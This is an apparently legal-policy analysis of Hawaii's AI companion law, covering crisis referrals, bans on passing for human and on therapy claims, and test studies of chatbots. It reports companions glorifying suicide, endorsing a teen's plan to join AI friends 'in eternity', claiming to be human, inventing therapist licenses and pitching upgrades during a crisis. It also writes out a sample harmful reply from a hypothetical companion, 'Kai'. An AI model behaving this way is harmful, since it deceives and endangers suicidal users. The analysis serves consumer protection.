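General chatbots now respond well when a user first discloses suicidal thoughts. In a test by Nepal and colleagues, the opening messages ranged from a wish never to wake up to a stated intent to die that day. Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the chatbot's first reply. Almost all of these first referrals named a specific service, and 73% of the first replies also asked about the user's safety.

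Companion apps did far worse than general chatbots in tests by Liao and colleagues, who collected their conversations before or around the time the Act took effect. For users with passive suicidal thoughts, crisis-referral coverage, presumably the share of conversations with any referral, was 5.4% for Character.AI and Replika and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The companions still offered some nonjudgmental listening, about 60% as much as the general chatbots, but they rarely told the user where to find help.

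Liao and colleagues also counted harmful behaviors, such as confirming a user's hopeless beliefs, playing down the danger or offering the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. The table gives the share of each product's 120 conversations that contained at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
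| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The scoring was done by a language model, GPT-5.4, which might have favored GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. But a competitor's model got the best result, and that bias can't easily explain the large gap between the top and bottom of the table. The simulated users were Singaporean and some wrote in local slang, so American users may get somewhat different replies. Grok's position in the table also shows that the companion label is an imperfect guide to risk.

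These two studies bear directly on what "reasonable efforts" means. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 models without any added instructions, and all of them gave referrals. A small firm that builds a companion on one of these models therefore starts with a model that refers users to help. If the finished companion doesn't, the firm's own instructions are a likely cause. It would then be very hard to call the firm's efforts reasonable if its companion's referral rate were near 5%. The findings also mean that the Act's referral duty applies to the kind of product that most needs it, even though most general assistants may fall outside the definition.

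Studies from 2025 found similar problems in products aimed at or popular with young people. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 25 chatbots and found that all ten general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companions did. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, the chatbots rarely gave crisis contacts unless the tester asked, except for a therapist character on PolyBuzz. Replika suggested a paid upgrade after the tester expressed suicidal thoughts. Subsection (c) does not expressly forbid a sales pitch at that moment. Snapchat's My AI was the only chatbot that always recognized when a user needed more support than a chatbot could give.

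*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten bots in 2025 and found that they handled veiled statements worse than explicit ones. All ten reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide, but three, including both companions in the sample, supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The test shows that this failure happens, but a sample of ten gives little indication of how often.

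In retests, newer models gave better first replies but did worse as the conversation continued. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that newer versions respond significantly better to explicit statements from simulated young users. Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors and found that all five newer versions stopped repeating the referral sooner. In OpenAI's two model lines, the average number of refusals after which the chatbot still repeated the referral fell by about half. The reason isn't clear from the data. Companies may have concluded that repeated referrals annoy people, or the change may be a side effect of training for something else. Either way, an operator that upgrades its underlying model should test its protocol again.

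Google told Hawaii lawmakers in a February statement, filed with Tolentino's testimony, that it immediately refers users of any age to crisis services when their messages appear to reflect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The tests of Gemini support this claim about referrals, but more than a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's conversations still contained repeated harmful behavior. The Act does not require operators to remember a user's earlier crisis, but OpenAI keeps notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next.

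### Do people use a referral, and does it help?

A referral helps only if the user acts on it. The best evidence comes from a Dutch experiment in late 2022, reported in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited visitors who had taken a self-test on the helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were not inclined to contact the helpline. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

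The researchers asked each of the 1,222 participants what was holding them back. Half then saw the standard advice, and half saw a message written for their reason, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline". Among the 772 people who finished, 35.7% of those shown the standard advice and 33.1% of those shown the tailored message chose the helpline, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who saw the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later.

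About a third of a reluctant group clicking through is encouraging, though the figure falls to 22% if none of the dropouts clicked. The trial had no group without the buttons, so it cannot prove that the forced choice caused the higher rate, but it suggests that a one-tap link is worth having. Nepal and colleagues take from suicide prevention training the idea that chatbots should ask what keeps a user from seeking help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help in their test did so. The trial's result is less encouraging for this idea. A conversation about the user's reasons might work better than a prewritten message, but the trial gives no evidence that it would. The most common reason was that people thought their problems weren't serious enough, and a companion can at least tell them that a crisis line is for them too.

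How an operator presents the referral could matter more than small gains in detection. The detector in the earlier example found 135 of the 150 users who showed explicit signs in a week. If a third of those 135 used the link, 45 would go on to a crisis service, compared with about 14 if a tenth did. Finding the other 15 users would add only five people at the higher rate. But companion users may click less often than visitors to a suicide prevention website, who have already gone looking for help.

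Users who click through to a crisis line may still not get mental health care. Crisis counselors often refer callers to it, but many don't go. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers to the American national lifeline in 2006 and 2007, of whom 41.9% followed through on a referral. The rate was 76.7% among people already in treatment and 26.1% among the rest. It was a little higher overall at a German chat service for young people, where 120 of 247 users said they had contacted the service or person their counselor recommended, according to *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*.

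These figures describe referrals by trained people, and users may take a companion's advice less seriously, or more seriously if they trust it. Evidence that crisis lines save lives is also limited. The systematic review found only two randomized trials of the lines and rated the study of lifeline callers as having a high risk of bias. The main argument for Hawaii's referral duty is therefore that it imposes little burden.

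### The deleted duty to prevent harmful content

In addition to the crisis protocol, the first draft of the bill would have required an operator to "adopt and maintain a protocol" for preventing suicide and self-harm content from reaching the user, including by showing a notice with a crisis referral.

Google asked the Senate to delete this clause. It called the clause duplicative of the crisis protocol and "not technically feasible", explaining that its products give no response when they identify a prompt or output that violates the rules. The Senate committees deleted the clause "as duplicative", and their report does not mention feasibility.

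The two clauses overlapped only partly. Both called for a referral, but one concerned what the user types and the other what the chatbot produces. A protocol for answering users may not cover a companion that brings up self-harm unprompted or praises a user's plan for it.

The feasibility objection is weaker still. Withholding a reply that breaks the rules is one way to prevent harmful content, so by Google's own explanation, it already did much of what the clause required. An app can display a notice even when the model gives no reply, if that was Google's concern, and Google wrote in the same statement that it immediately refers such users to crisis services. California requires a prevention protocol too, as Coffield pointed out in the April hearing file that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's testimony. No protocol would catch everything, but the clause required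 only a protocol, not a guarantee that it would always work.

After the deletion, no provision in subsection (c) expressly requires an operator to stop a companion from encouraging suicide. Oddly, subsection (c)(5) does require reasonable measures to keep a companion from encouraging a user of any age to seriously injure "another person". The conference committee added that provision, according to the Hawaii Legislature's report on the final draft.

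The state could argue that the act still requires operators to prohibit responses that promote suicide or self-harm. A protocol for responding to suicidal users is hardly adequate if it lets the companion encourage suicide, and the words "not limited to" leave room for more than a referral. From 2028, operators must also report their protocols for prohibiting such responses, which presupposes that they have them. But a duty to report a protocol is not clearly a duty to create one, and an operator could point out that lawmakers removed the clause that would have created that duty. Some lawmakers may not have noticed the removal, since the conference committee's report in late April still described the bill as requiring protocols "to prevent the production of suicidal ideations".

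This gap matters because the harm is not rare in tests. Once simulated users had begun to plan suicide, 170 of Liao and colleagues' 240 companion conversations contained at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave information about methods. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Self-reports can't show what the chatbot wrote or how the young person understood it, but even a much lower true rate would be serious. If a companion added a hotline number to any of these replies, its operator could argue that it had met the referral duty.

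Still, a duty to prevent content could have led cautious companies to block the whole subject. In the April file, Roxanne Bolden, executive director of the disability organization Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, wrote that many disabled residents rely on conversational AI to communicate, find information and speak up for themselves. She asked lawmakers to ensure that safety protocols would not "inadvertently block" disability-related or mental health support, especially for people in crisis looking for accessible information.

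The Legislature did not add such a safeguard. The enacted wording still works fairly well for these users, because it requires the companion to add a referral but never to withhold a reply. Someone who uses a chatbot to put thoughts into words may be unable to call a hotline without it. A protocol that locks the chat and displays a telephone number would comply with (c)(1) but make matters worse for that person.

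### Not passing for human during a crisis

Subsection (c)(4), the rule against passing for human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis intervention, came from the Attorney General's office. The original bill had a broader rule for minors only, which would have restricted claims to be human or sentient, statements simulating emotional dependence, and romantic innuendo. In February the office warned that this rule might violate free speech protections and was vague in places. It recommended a narrower rule, limited to moments of crisis but protecting users of all ages, and supplied the wording. The Senate committees adopted it almost unchanged in S.D. 1. The change removed a rule that would have protected children in every conversation, but it extended protection to adults in a crisis, when a false belief could do the most damage.

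The narrower rule still covers a lot because the office also defined "crisis intervention" broadly, as communication intended to give immediate support to a user who seeks help for, refers to or expresses self-harm or suicide. This definition includes a companion's own comforting words to someone who has just mentioned suicide, as well as a hotline counselor's words. On this reading, the rule applies as soon as the companion responds supportively, whether or not the user contacts a hotline.

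The broad reading of (c)(4) is more convincing than a narrow one that covers only users who are looking for a hotline or already using one. An operator might defend the narrow reading by pointing out that (c)(4) refers to crisis intervention "services", a word missing from the Attorney General's proposal, and arguing that a chatbot's kind reply is not a service. But a user who has found a human counselor is in less danger of mistaking the companion for one, so the narrow reading would leave out most of the people whom the rule can help.

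The State Council on Mental Health, which advises the state on policy, gave the best reason for the rule in its April testimony. The council wrote that a young person may know at first that they are talking to a chatbot, but their judgment may change as suicidal thoughts worsen, and someone who only wants an answer may care less whether it comes from a person or a machine. The council therefore considered clear disclosure an important safeguard.

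The Act's test doesn't quite fit this concern because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, while the council was describing someone whose judgment is failing. A companion that says it has been "lying awake" might fool a user in crisis but not a reasonable person who downloaded an app full of invented characters. A careful operator would therefore have the companion stop claiming a body, a home or a childhood once the protocol starts, even if such claims are harmless in ordinary role-play.

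The clause forbids deception but does not require the companion to announce that it is an AI. It is unclear whether the companion should do so anyway, because the evidence is indirect. A reminder could help because a user who thinks the companion is a person may expect it to send help, while one who knows it is an AI has a reason to contact someone who can. Many people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* were wary of human services, which suggests that learning they were talking to a machine would not necessarily drive them away.

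Tobin's statement to House members in March gives a reason not to rely on reminders. Tobin said that people harmed by chatbots still feel they have an emotional partner even when a disclosure helps them understand that they don't. The statement, which is in the file that opens with the Hawaii State Department of Education's testimony, summarizes what such people say and is not a study. A blunt reminder could also feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in the companion, much like the sudden change of character in the alien example. None of these sources compared users who saw a reminder with users who didn't. The safest course is probably to give the reminder once, in the companion's usual voice, and to connect it to something practical, such as the fact that the companion cannot come over or call for help.

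### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a user tells an AI companion called Kai that everyone would be better off without them and that they have thought about ending their life.

Kai could reply: "I'm glad you told me. Are you safe right now? I'm an AI, so I can't come to you, but you can call or text 988 at any hour and a trained counselor will answer. I'll keep talking with you either way, and if you don't know how to start, we can write the first text together." This reply refers the user to a crisis service, as (c)(1) requires, and avoids passing for human, as (c)(4) requires. Kai also asks about the user's safety and offers to keep talking, neither of which the Act requires.

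Or Kai could reply: "I know how tired you are. I'm as real as you are, and I've been lying awake worrying about you. Forget everyone else and stay here with me tonight." Here Kai gives no referral and claims to be human during a crisis. One such reply alone would not put the operator in breach, but the operator would be in breach if it had no protocol or had written Kai to talk this way. If Kai had left out the second sentence and ended with "or call 988", the operator could argue that it had met both clauses, although Kai would still be telling a suicidal person to forget everyone else.

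## Keeping an AI companion from claiming to offer professional therapy

Kai might also tell the user, "I'm a trained therapist, so you don't need to call anyone." Subsection (c)(3) deals with such claims. Under it, an operator must "not cause or program" a companion to make "any representation or statement" that "indicates" that it is "designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care".

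The ban restricts what a companion conveys about itself. It doesn't stop a companion from talking about grief, asking what set off a panic attack or leading the user through a breathing exercise, even one that a therapist might use. A companion probably complies even if it holds something like a therapy session every night, as long as it never calls it therapy, but it may violate the ban if it calls itself a counselor, even if it offers only small talk.

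### The words of the ban

"Program" is easier to interpret than "cause." An operator programs a claim when it writes the claim into the companion's instructions, greeting or character description. "Cause" must cover something more, or lawmakers would not have needed it. A likely example is training a model on transcripts in which therapists mention their credentials.

A single "representation or statement" is enough, and a representation need not be in words. A portrait of the companion in an office with a framed diploma might count. But the companion itself must make the representation or statement. An advertisement that calls the product "your AI therapist" is the company's statement, so (c)(3) may not cover it, although the general ban on deceptive practices in section 480-2 could. The advertisement would also help the state prove what the companion's vaguer remarks meant.

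"Indicates" covers more than "states". A companion that opens with "Let's continue your treatment" has indicated a profession without naming it.

The most awkward words in the ban are "designed to provide", because they refer to the product's purpose, and a chatbot that lies about its credentials seldom mentions that. The better reading is that when a companion claims a license while listening to someone's troubles, it indicates that it is there to treat them. Because "I'm a licensed psychologist" is literally a claim about the speaker's past, an operator could argue that it reveals nothing about what the software is for, especially if the character also claims to be human. But the Office of Consumer Protection, which enforces the state's consumer protection laws, and the House Judiciary committee both summarized the ban as covering claims that a service "provides" professional care, and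 neither treated design as a separate thing to prove.

The Act doesn't define "professional mental or behavioral health care". "Professional" excludes the ordinary support of a friend, such as "I'm here for you", and "behavioral" presumably includes addiction counseling. The phrase doesn't cover other professions, so a companion can pose as a lawyer or a heart surgeon without breaching (c)(3). By contrast, Colorado's companion law covers attorneys, dietitians and other health care providers, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

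### How the ban grew stricter

The bill included the ban from the start, but in a much weaker form. In the text that the Hawaii Legislature received in January, the ban applied only to an operator that acted "knowingly or intentionally", and only to statements that "explicitly" indicated professional care. The state would have needed evidence of what people inside the company knew or wanted, and a companion could have implied that it offered professional care without violating the ban. Both limits remained in the next four versions, from the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD1* to H.D. 2. Hawaii's lawmakers may not have written the wording themselves. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March that the bill closely resembled an Oregon law and bills in five other states.

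On April 1, the Office of Consumer Protection asked the House Judiciary committee to remove the intent requirement. The office argued that it raised the burden of proof and was inconsistent with section 480-2, which does not require the state to prove intent. The office's statement is in the file that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's testimony.

That inconsistency had become plainer as the bill advanced. In its *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) for a March 4 Senate hearing, the Attorney General's office had recommended making any violation an unfair or deceptive practice "within the meaning of section 480-2". H.D. 2 had this wording but still required intent for therapy claims. The Office of Consumer Protection had not raised the problem in its statements for the February 10, March 4 and March 24 hearings. Once it did, the committee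 agreed to delete the intent requirement, the first amendment listed in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026). A company that never looked at its companion's conversations can therefore no longer use ignorance of them as a defense.

The conference draft dropped the word "explicitly," which was still in H.D. 3, but none of the 17 amendments in the Hawaii State Legislature's conference report mentions the change. Like the switch to "and" in the definition of an operator, it could only count as a technical amendment, yet it extends the ban to implied claims as well as explicit ones. An operator might argue that the committee intended no substantive change, but that argument is weak because a court would have to restore a word missing from the text both chambers passed.

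| Version | Must the operator act knowingly or intentionally? | Must the claim be explicit? | Separate therapy clause for minors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, S.D. 1, S.D. 2 and H.D. 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| H.D. 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H.D. 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C.D. 1 (the Act) | No | No | No |

The last column shows where the conference committee weakened the law. In the March 24 file from the Hawaii State Legislature, Tobin asked lawmakers to copy a section of House Bill 1782, a separate bill on chatbots and minors, into SB 3001. H.D. 2 included that section's therapy clause, which would have required operators to take reasonable measures against representations that would reasonably lead a minor to believe that the service "is providing professional mental health, medical, or therapeutic services".

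Google asked the Judiciary committee to delete the whole group of restrictions that contained this clause. The committee kept the clause in H.D. 3, but the conference committee removed it. The conference report refers only to deleted language on "certain representations or engagement techniques".

The H.D. 3 clause that was left out of the Act covered medical services as well as mental health care, and it depended on what a child was likely to believe. It also required operators to prevent a companion's claims even if they had done nothing to cause them. If a companion falsely tells a 14-year-old that it has worked as a psychologist, H.D. 3 offered the child clearer protection than the Act does.

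A later Senate draft of House Bill 1782, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), replaced the requirement to take reasonable measures against therapy claims with a rule that providers must not "knowingly allow" them. By making the provider's intent matter, this change would have brought back much of the difficulty that the Office of Consumer Protection had complained about.

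### When a model invents the claim

Subsection (c)(3) requires only that the operator not "cause or program" an AI companion to claim that it offers professional therapy. The wording differs for other duties. Subsections (c)(4) and (c)(5) require reasonable measures to "prevent" certain outputs, and subsection (d)(2) requires operators not to "allow" outputs that discourage a minor from leaving the conversation.

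Under this wording, an operator that wrote a therapist persona cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care elsewhere. But an operator that did not write one can argue that it did not cause a claim the model generated on its own, and that lawmakers would have written "prevent" or "allow" if they had wanted to hold it responsible.

The state could answer that the model is part of the operator's product. The operator chose it, wrote its instructions and put it in front of the user, so the operator caused everything it produces. On that view, (c)(3) would require operators to guarantee that no such claim ever appears. Kubo told senators, in the February file that opens with Tolentino's testimony, that a small firm cannot give that guarantee. That reading would also make the word "program" redundant. A court may well adopt a middle reading, under which an operator causes a claim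 if its own choices made the claim substantially more likely.

There is good evidence that an operator's choices can do this. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, put four questions about the source and limits of their knowledge to 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Under neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. Diep then assigned them professional personas:

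| Persona in the instructions | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models falsely claimed to have gone through medical school and surgical residencies. But the percentages don't measure how often models claimed false credentials, because an answer counted against a model if it merely failed to mention being AI. Diep also did not test a therapist persona, and the instructions had already given the models human careers.

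The study is more useful for interpreting "cause" because the models and questions stayed the same while the persona changed, so the persona was responsible for the drop. An operator that describes its character as a renowned psychologist with 25 years of experience can hardly attribute the character's made-up degree to the model.

Asking a model whether it is an AI doesn't reliably get a truthful answer. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text and voice models admit to being AI when a user asks. The models often did under ordinary instructions, but much less often when playing a character such as "a female called Jane", and almost never when their instructions forbade it. Neither study measured how often companion apps claim to have a therapist's license.

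An AI companion does not comply with (c)(3) just by disclosing that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues distinguish what a system is from the role it plays, and would let an AI answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" as long as it never denies being an AI. "I'm an AI, and I'm your therapist" would seem to be acceptable to them, but it is an especially clear breach of Hawaii's ban because it presents therapy as the AI's purpose.

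Role-play also raises doubt about whether a statement indicates anything. If a user sets up a hospital drama and the companion plays the psychiatrist, a line such as "I've reviewed your chart" is part of the user's story. But if the user steps out of the story and asks whether the companion is really qualified, role-play no longer explains a "yes."

### Six cases

An operator would almost certainly breach the ban by offering a character called Dr. Mele, "licensed psychologist", who invites users to begin a session. The operator wrote the title, and the invitation implies that the character provides therapy. A psychologist in a murder mystery who questions suspects and never offers to treat the user is different, because the title is only part of the plot.

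In the second case, the companion's instructions mention no profession, but when a user asks whether it is qualified to help, it says it is licensed and makes up a license number. This is plainly the kind of statement the act forbids, so the dispute would be over whether the operator caused it. The first time this happens, the operator probably has not. If users complain and the operator changes nothing, the state has a stronger case, but it must still persuade a court that failing to act counts as causing the statement. If Dr. Mele had given the number, the operator could not deny causing the statement, since the false number follows naturally from the false title.

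A therapist character made by a user is a harder case because the user wrote the claim and the operator's system turned it into conversation. If only its creator talks to the character, the operator has a good defense because the user programmed the claim and knows it is untrue. The defense weakens if the operator publishes the character to others, and weakens further if it recommends the character to people looking for mental health support, because the operator is then choosing to show the claim to users who had no part in writing it. Such characters can be dangerous. Character.AI's therapist character had the worst record of harmful replies in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

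The fourth case, the "wellness coach", depends on what the coach offers. A coach that offers "a treatment plan for your depression" claims to provide professional mental health care, whatever its title, while one that helps with sleep, exercise and everyday stress does not. When the ban covered only explicit claims, an operator might have kept the treatment offer and avoided the word "therapist", but it would be unwise to try this now. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned lawmakers in the April file that the bill might inadvertently cover wellness apps, but it was objecting to a broad definition that the conference committee later replaced.

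In the fifth case, the app displays "Not a real therapist" below a chat in which the character says it has treated hundreds of patients. The ban covers "any" statement and has no exception for one that a disclaimer contradicts. Lawmakers wrote a similar exception into H.D. 3, which would have let a chatbot claim to be human to a minor if a clear disclosure appeared at the same moment. The therapy clause in the same list had no such exception.

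The research gives little reason to want a disclaimer. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice with disclaimers in different positions and generally still found the advice credible. Bold disclaimers at the end had the most influence on average, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. Participants also trusted medical and wellness content more than financial content, which suggests that disclaimers about therapy may not work well.

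The effect could differ in a companion app, because reading a paragraph is quite different from talking every night to a character that remembers you. Gausen and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing labels they see often, so the effect may well be smaller. Diep cites another experiment, in which warning people about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust in a chatbot with an authoritative style. A disclaimer is still worth having, but mainly as a supplement to a companion that tells the truth. The disclaimer might also show that the operator meant no harm, but the state no longer has to prove intent.

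The last case is a chatbot that treats depression and truthfully says that clinicians design and supervise it. If it isn't designed to simulate a relationship, it is not an AI companion and the ban doesn't apply. But it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot is designed that way. The title of a pilot study of Ash, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), names both social and mental health, and a chatbot that serves both might well remember its users and ask how they are feeling.

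The Act has no exception for true claims or licensed supervision, so if the supervised product is a companion, the Act read literally forbids the chatbot to describe its own purpose. The operator could have it say that licensed clinicians review its safety alerts, as Sona's did, because that describes the clinicians' work rather than what the companion provides. A court might hesitate to call a true statement deceptive, and the free-speech objection to the ban is strongest in this case.

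### Steps for an operator

The easiest step is to tell the model specifically what it must not claim. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, Diep found that adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised the share of answers that acknowledged being AI only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. A companion's instructions could go further and tell the model that it has no license, clinical training or patients, and that it should say so whenever the subject comes up, though Diep did not test that wording. An operator should not rely on instructions alone, since a third of the answers left out the acknowledgment even with the better instruction.

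The operator should also review every persona's name, title, portrait, greeting and life story, and remove degrees, years of practice and references to patients. Removing these false claims is more reliable than instructing the model to be honest about them later. User-made characters are best reviewed before publication and again before the operator recommends them. Each persona needs its own review because the same models behaved very differently as a financial advisor and as a neurosurgeon. A larger model is no substitute for this review, since models of similar size also differed a great deal.

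The operator can also check replies before the user sees them. A simple filter could look for phrases such as "my patients" or "as your therapist" and have the companion write a new reply when it finds one. It would need a second stage that checks context, because "I'm not a licensed therapist" uses much the same words as the claim it denies. Even a small firm can add this check without changing the model.

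Test conversations show whether these measures work. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a method that an operator could adapt. A language model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user, each of which had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in all. The pilot study of Ash used the same method for 90 conversations and had two different models score them, which helps to catch quirks in one model's scoring.

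An operator would want to add its own questions about credentials, both direct ones such as "Are you licensed?" and open ones like Diep's "How did you acquire your knowledge?" A model that answers the direct question truthfully may still invent a career in reply to the open one. The tests should also ask about credentials during role-play and after the user has described a serious problem, when a false claim would matter most. Ten turns is short for a conversation with a companion, so some test conversations should run much longer.

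A small test can miss rare false claims. If a companion makes no false claims in 300 test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if 2,000 users a week asked about its qualifications, up to 20 of them would get a false answer. With 3,000 test conversations and no false claims, that upper limit falls to about two.

Finally, the operator should keep records of its tests and any changes it made afterward. Tobey and colleagues describe rules proposed by Colorado's Attorney General that would weigh testing, monitoring, fixes and documentation when judging whether a company took "reasonable measures" under that state's law. Hawaii's ban has no such standard, so good records would not excuse an operator that programmed its companion to make a banned claim. If the model produced the claim without being programmed to, the records could help show that the operator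 did not cause it. But if an operator's own tests found that its companion claimed to be licensed in one of 20 conversations, and it released the companion unchanged, those records would be the state's best evidence against it.

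## Why lawmakers singled out claims to be a therapist

The Act gives no reason for barring AI companions from claiming to offer professional mental health care. Some reasons appear in committee reports, press releases and testimony, while others can only be inferred.

### What legislators said

In the Act's opening findings, the Hawaii Legislature lists five concerns about minors and chatbots. One is that minors have relied on AI for emotional support, mental health guidance or crisis help "beyond the systems' intended purpose or capability". Another is that they may mistake a chatbot for a human or a sentient being. Neither concern is about chatbots posing as therapists. The only court case in the findings is New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. The Legislature cites it when discussing the addictive design of social media.

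The findings can't be the origin of the ban. The ban was in the bill in January, and the conference committee added the findings in late April, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on the final draft. The committee probably took the passage on mental health guidance from a House bill on chatbots and minors, which contains the same passage. The Act therefore opens with concern about children who rely on AI for mental health guidance, although the final draft dropped the therapy clause written for them.

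Still, the finding about reliance fits the ban fairly well. A companion that says it is designed to provide therapy misleads its user about its "intended purpose", and the user may then rely on it too much.

The committee reports discuss deception in general. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* (2026), the Senate Judiciary committee warned that AI that "mimics human empathy or provides false information" may deceive vulnerable groups. It added that minors lack the maturity to distinguish simulated empathy from genuine human interaction. The first point repeats the Office of Consumer Protection's February testimony almost word for word, and the second closely follows the Department of Education's. Both agencies' testimony is in the file that opens with Tolentino's. "False information" could include a false credential, but the conference committee omitted those words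 when it repeated the rest of the warning.

The office of Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, who chaired one of the two committees that first heard the bill, came closest to discussing the ban directly. A February press release, the Hawaii Senate Majority's *Senate Commerce and Consumer Protection Chair Jarrett Keohokalole Announces Committee Passage*, described the ban as one on "deceptive representations" of AI as a human or as a provider of professional mental health care, but didn't explain why such claims are worse than others. The press release on final passage, which Hawai'i Free Press' *SB3001* (2026) reprinted, didn't mention the ban. In it, Keohokalole talked about protecting young people, and Representative Trish La Chica praised the bill for having no broad exemptions.

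### What witnesses said

No witness at the first hearing discussed therapist claims. Google asked senators to delete several neighboring clauses but requested no change to the ban. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the bill in March because of its data rules, broad definitions and annual report, but it didn't object to the ban either. Its letter is in the March 18 House file that opens with a statement by Hayashi (2026), the state's superintendent of education.

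In March, Coffield wrote in support of the ban that people in acute distress should never mistake a chatbot for a therapist, a crisis worker or a human they can trust. Tia Hartsock, who directs the governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience, also supported the ban that month. She told lawmakers that the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for American psychologists, supports restrictions on misrepresenting AI as a mental health provider. The Hawaii State Health Planning and Development Agency (2026) backed a similar rule for minors in House Bill 1782.

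William Caron, who testified as an individual, complained that H.D. 1 had weakened the ban, although the ban's limits were the same as in the original bill. Caron also described a local incident in which AI personas sent romantically suggestive messages to a 12-year-old Hawaii girl. The incident is a good reason to regulate companions, but it is unrelated to posing as a therapist. These statements are in the March 24 file that opens with the Hawaii State Department of Education's testimony.

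Lawmakers most likely adopted the ban as part of a template. The bill closely resembled bills in several other states, and the first Senate committees wanted "parity with other states that have adopted similar laws", according to their report (Hawaii State Legislature). The ban then survived because it burdened large companies very little. It originally covered only deliberate, explicit claims, which Google had no obvious reason to make. By the time lawmakers removed those limits, the bill had broad support. No legislator voted against the final version, according to Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026).

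A better reason to single out therapy, though also an inference, is that it consists largely of talk, so a chatbot can seem to provide the whole service. A companion that claims to be a surgeon can't perform surgery. A companion could pose as a lawyer just as easily as a therapist, but people generally come to companions to talk about their feelings rather than legal problems.

### How many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice

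The case for the ban rests partly on the fact that young people already ask chatbots for mental health advice. Coffield cited a nationally representative survey from 2025, published in a journal of the American Medical Association, in which about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 reported using AI chatbots for this purpose. Of those users, 66% asked for advice at least monthly and about 93% found it helpful.

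About 125 of every 1,000 people in that age group use chatbots this way, and about 80 do so every month. Some of them are probably in danger. Coffield also cited federal figures for 2023 showing that 20% of high school students had seriously considered attempting suicide. If the rate were the same among the chatbot users, about 25 of the 125 would have seriously considered it.

The survey is good evidence of demand, but it provides little evidence about false titles. It covered chatbots in general, and many respondents had probably used an assistant such as ChatGPT, which doesn't normally call itself a therapist and may not be an AI companion under the Act. If so, many young people will take mental health advice from a chatbot that claims no qualification, and banning such claims would not change the advice they get.

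### What a professional title adds

People tend to trust a professional title, which is why states restrict who may use one. It is less clear how much a title adds to people's trust in a chatbot. No witness at the March hearings cited an experiment comparing the same advice with and without a title. In *The Transparency Trap*, readers generally found advice credible despite disclaimers, so a title might not raise their trust much further.

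A professional title implies more than good advice. A licensed psychologist has completed years of training, must keep patients' disclosures confidential with limited exceptions, and can lose the license for misconduct. A user who believes that a companion is a therapist may assume that all of this is true of the companion. But the companion has no license, and a user harmed by its advice can't ask a licensing board to stop it from practicing.

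The false promise of confidentiality may matter most, because people tell therapists things that they tell nobody else. S.D. 2 would have limited the personal data that operators could collect, barred them from using it for targeted advertising, and required stronger protection for sensitive data, including anything that revealed a user's mental or emotional state. NetChoice and TechNet, another technology trade group, argued that such rules belonged in general privacy legislation. The rules were gone by H.D. 3, and the conference committee did not restore them. Other privacy laws may still apply, but nothing in the Act stops an operator from using what a user confides to choose which advertisements to show. The ban does make it harder for a companion to get users to confide in it by posing as a therapist.

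In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a service for making custom chatbots. The groups alleged that therapist characters on these services claimed to be licensed and promised confidentiality that the companies' terms contradicted. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation of both companies, saying that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. Neither the complaint nor the investigation is a finding of wrongdoing, but they show that regulators were treating these claims as possible consumer deception before Hawaii's bill existed, and Texas was relying on its general consumer law. Such a case was therefore already possible, and Hawaii's ban makes it easier to bring.

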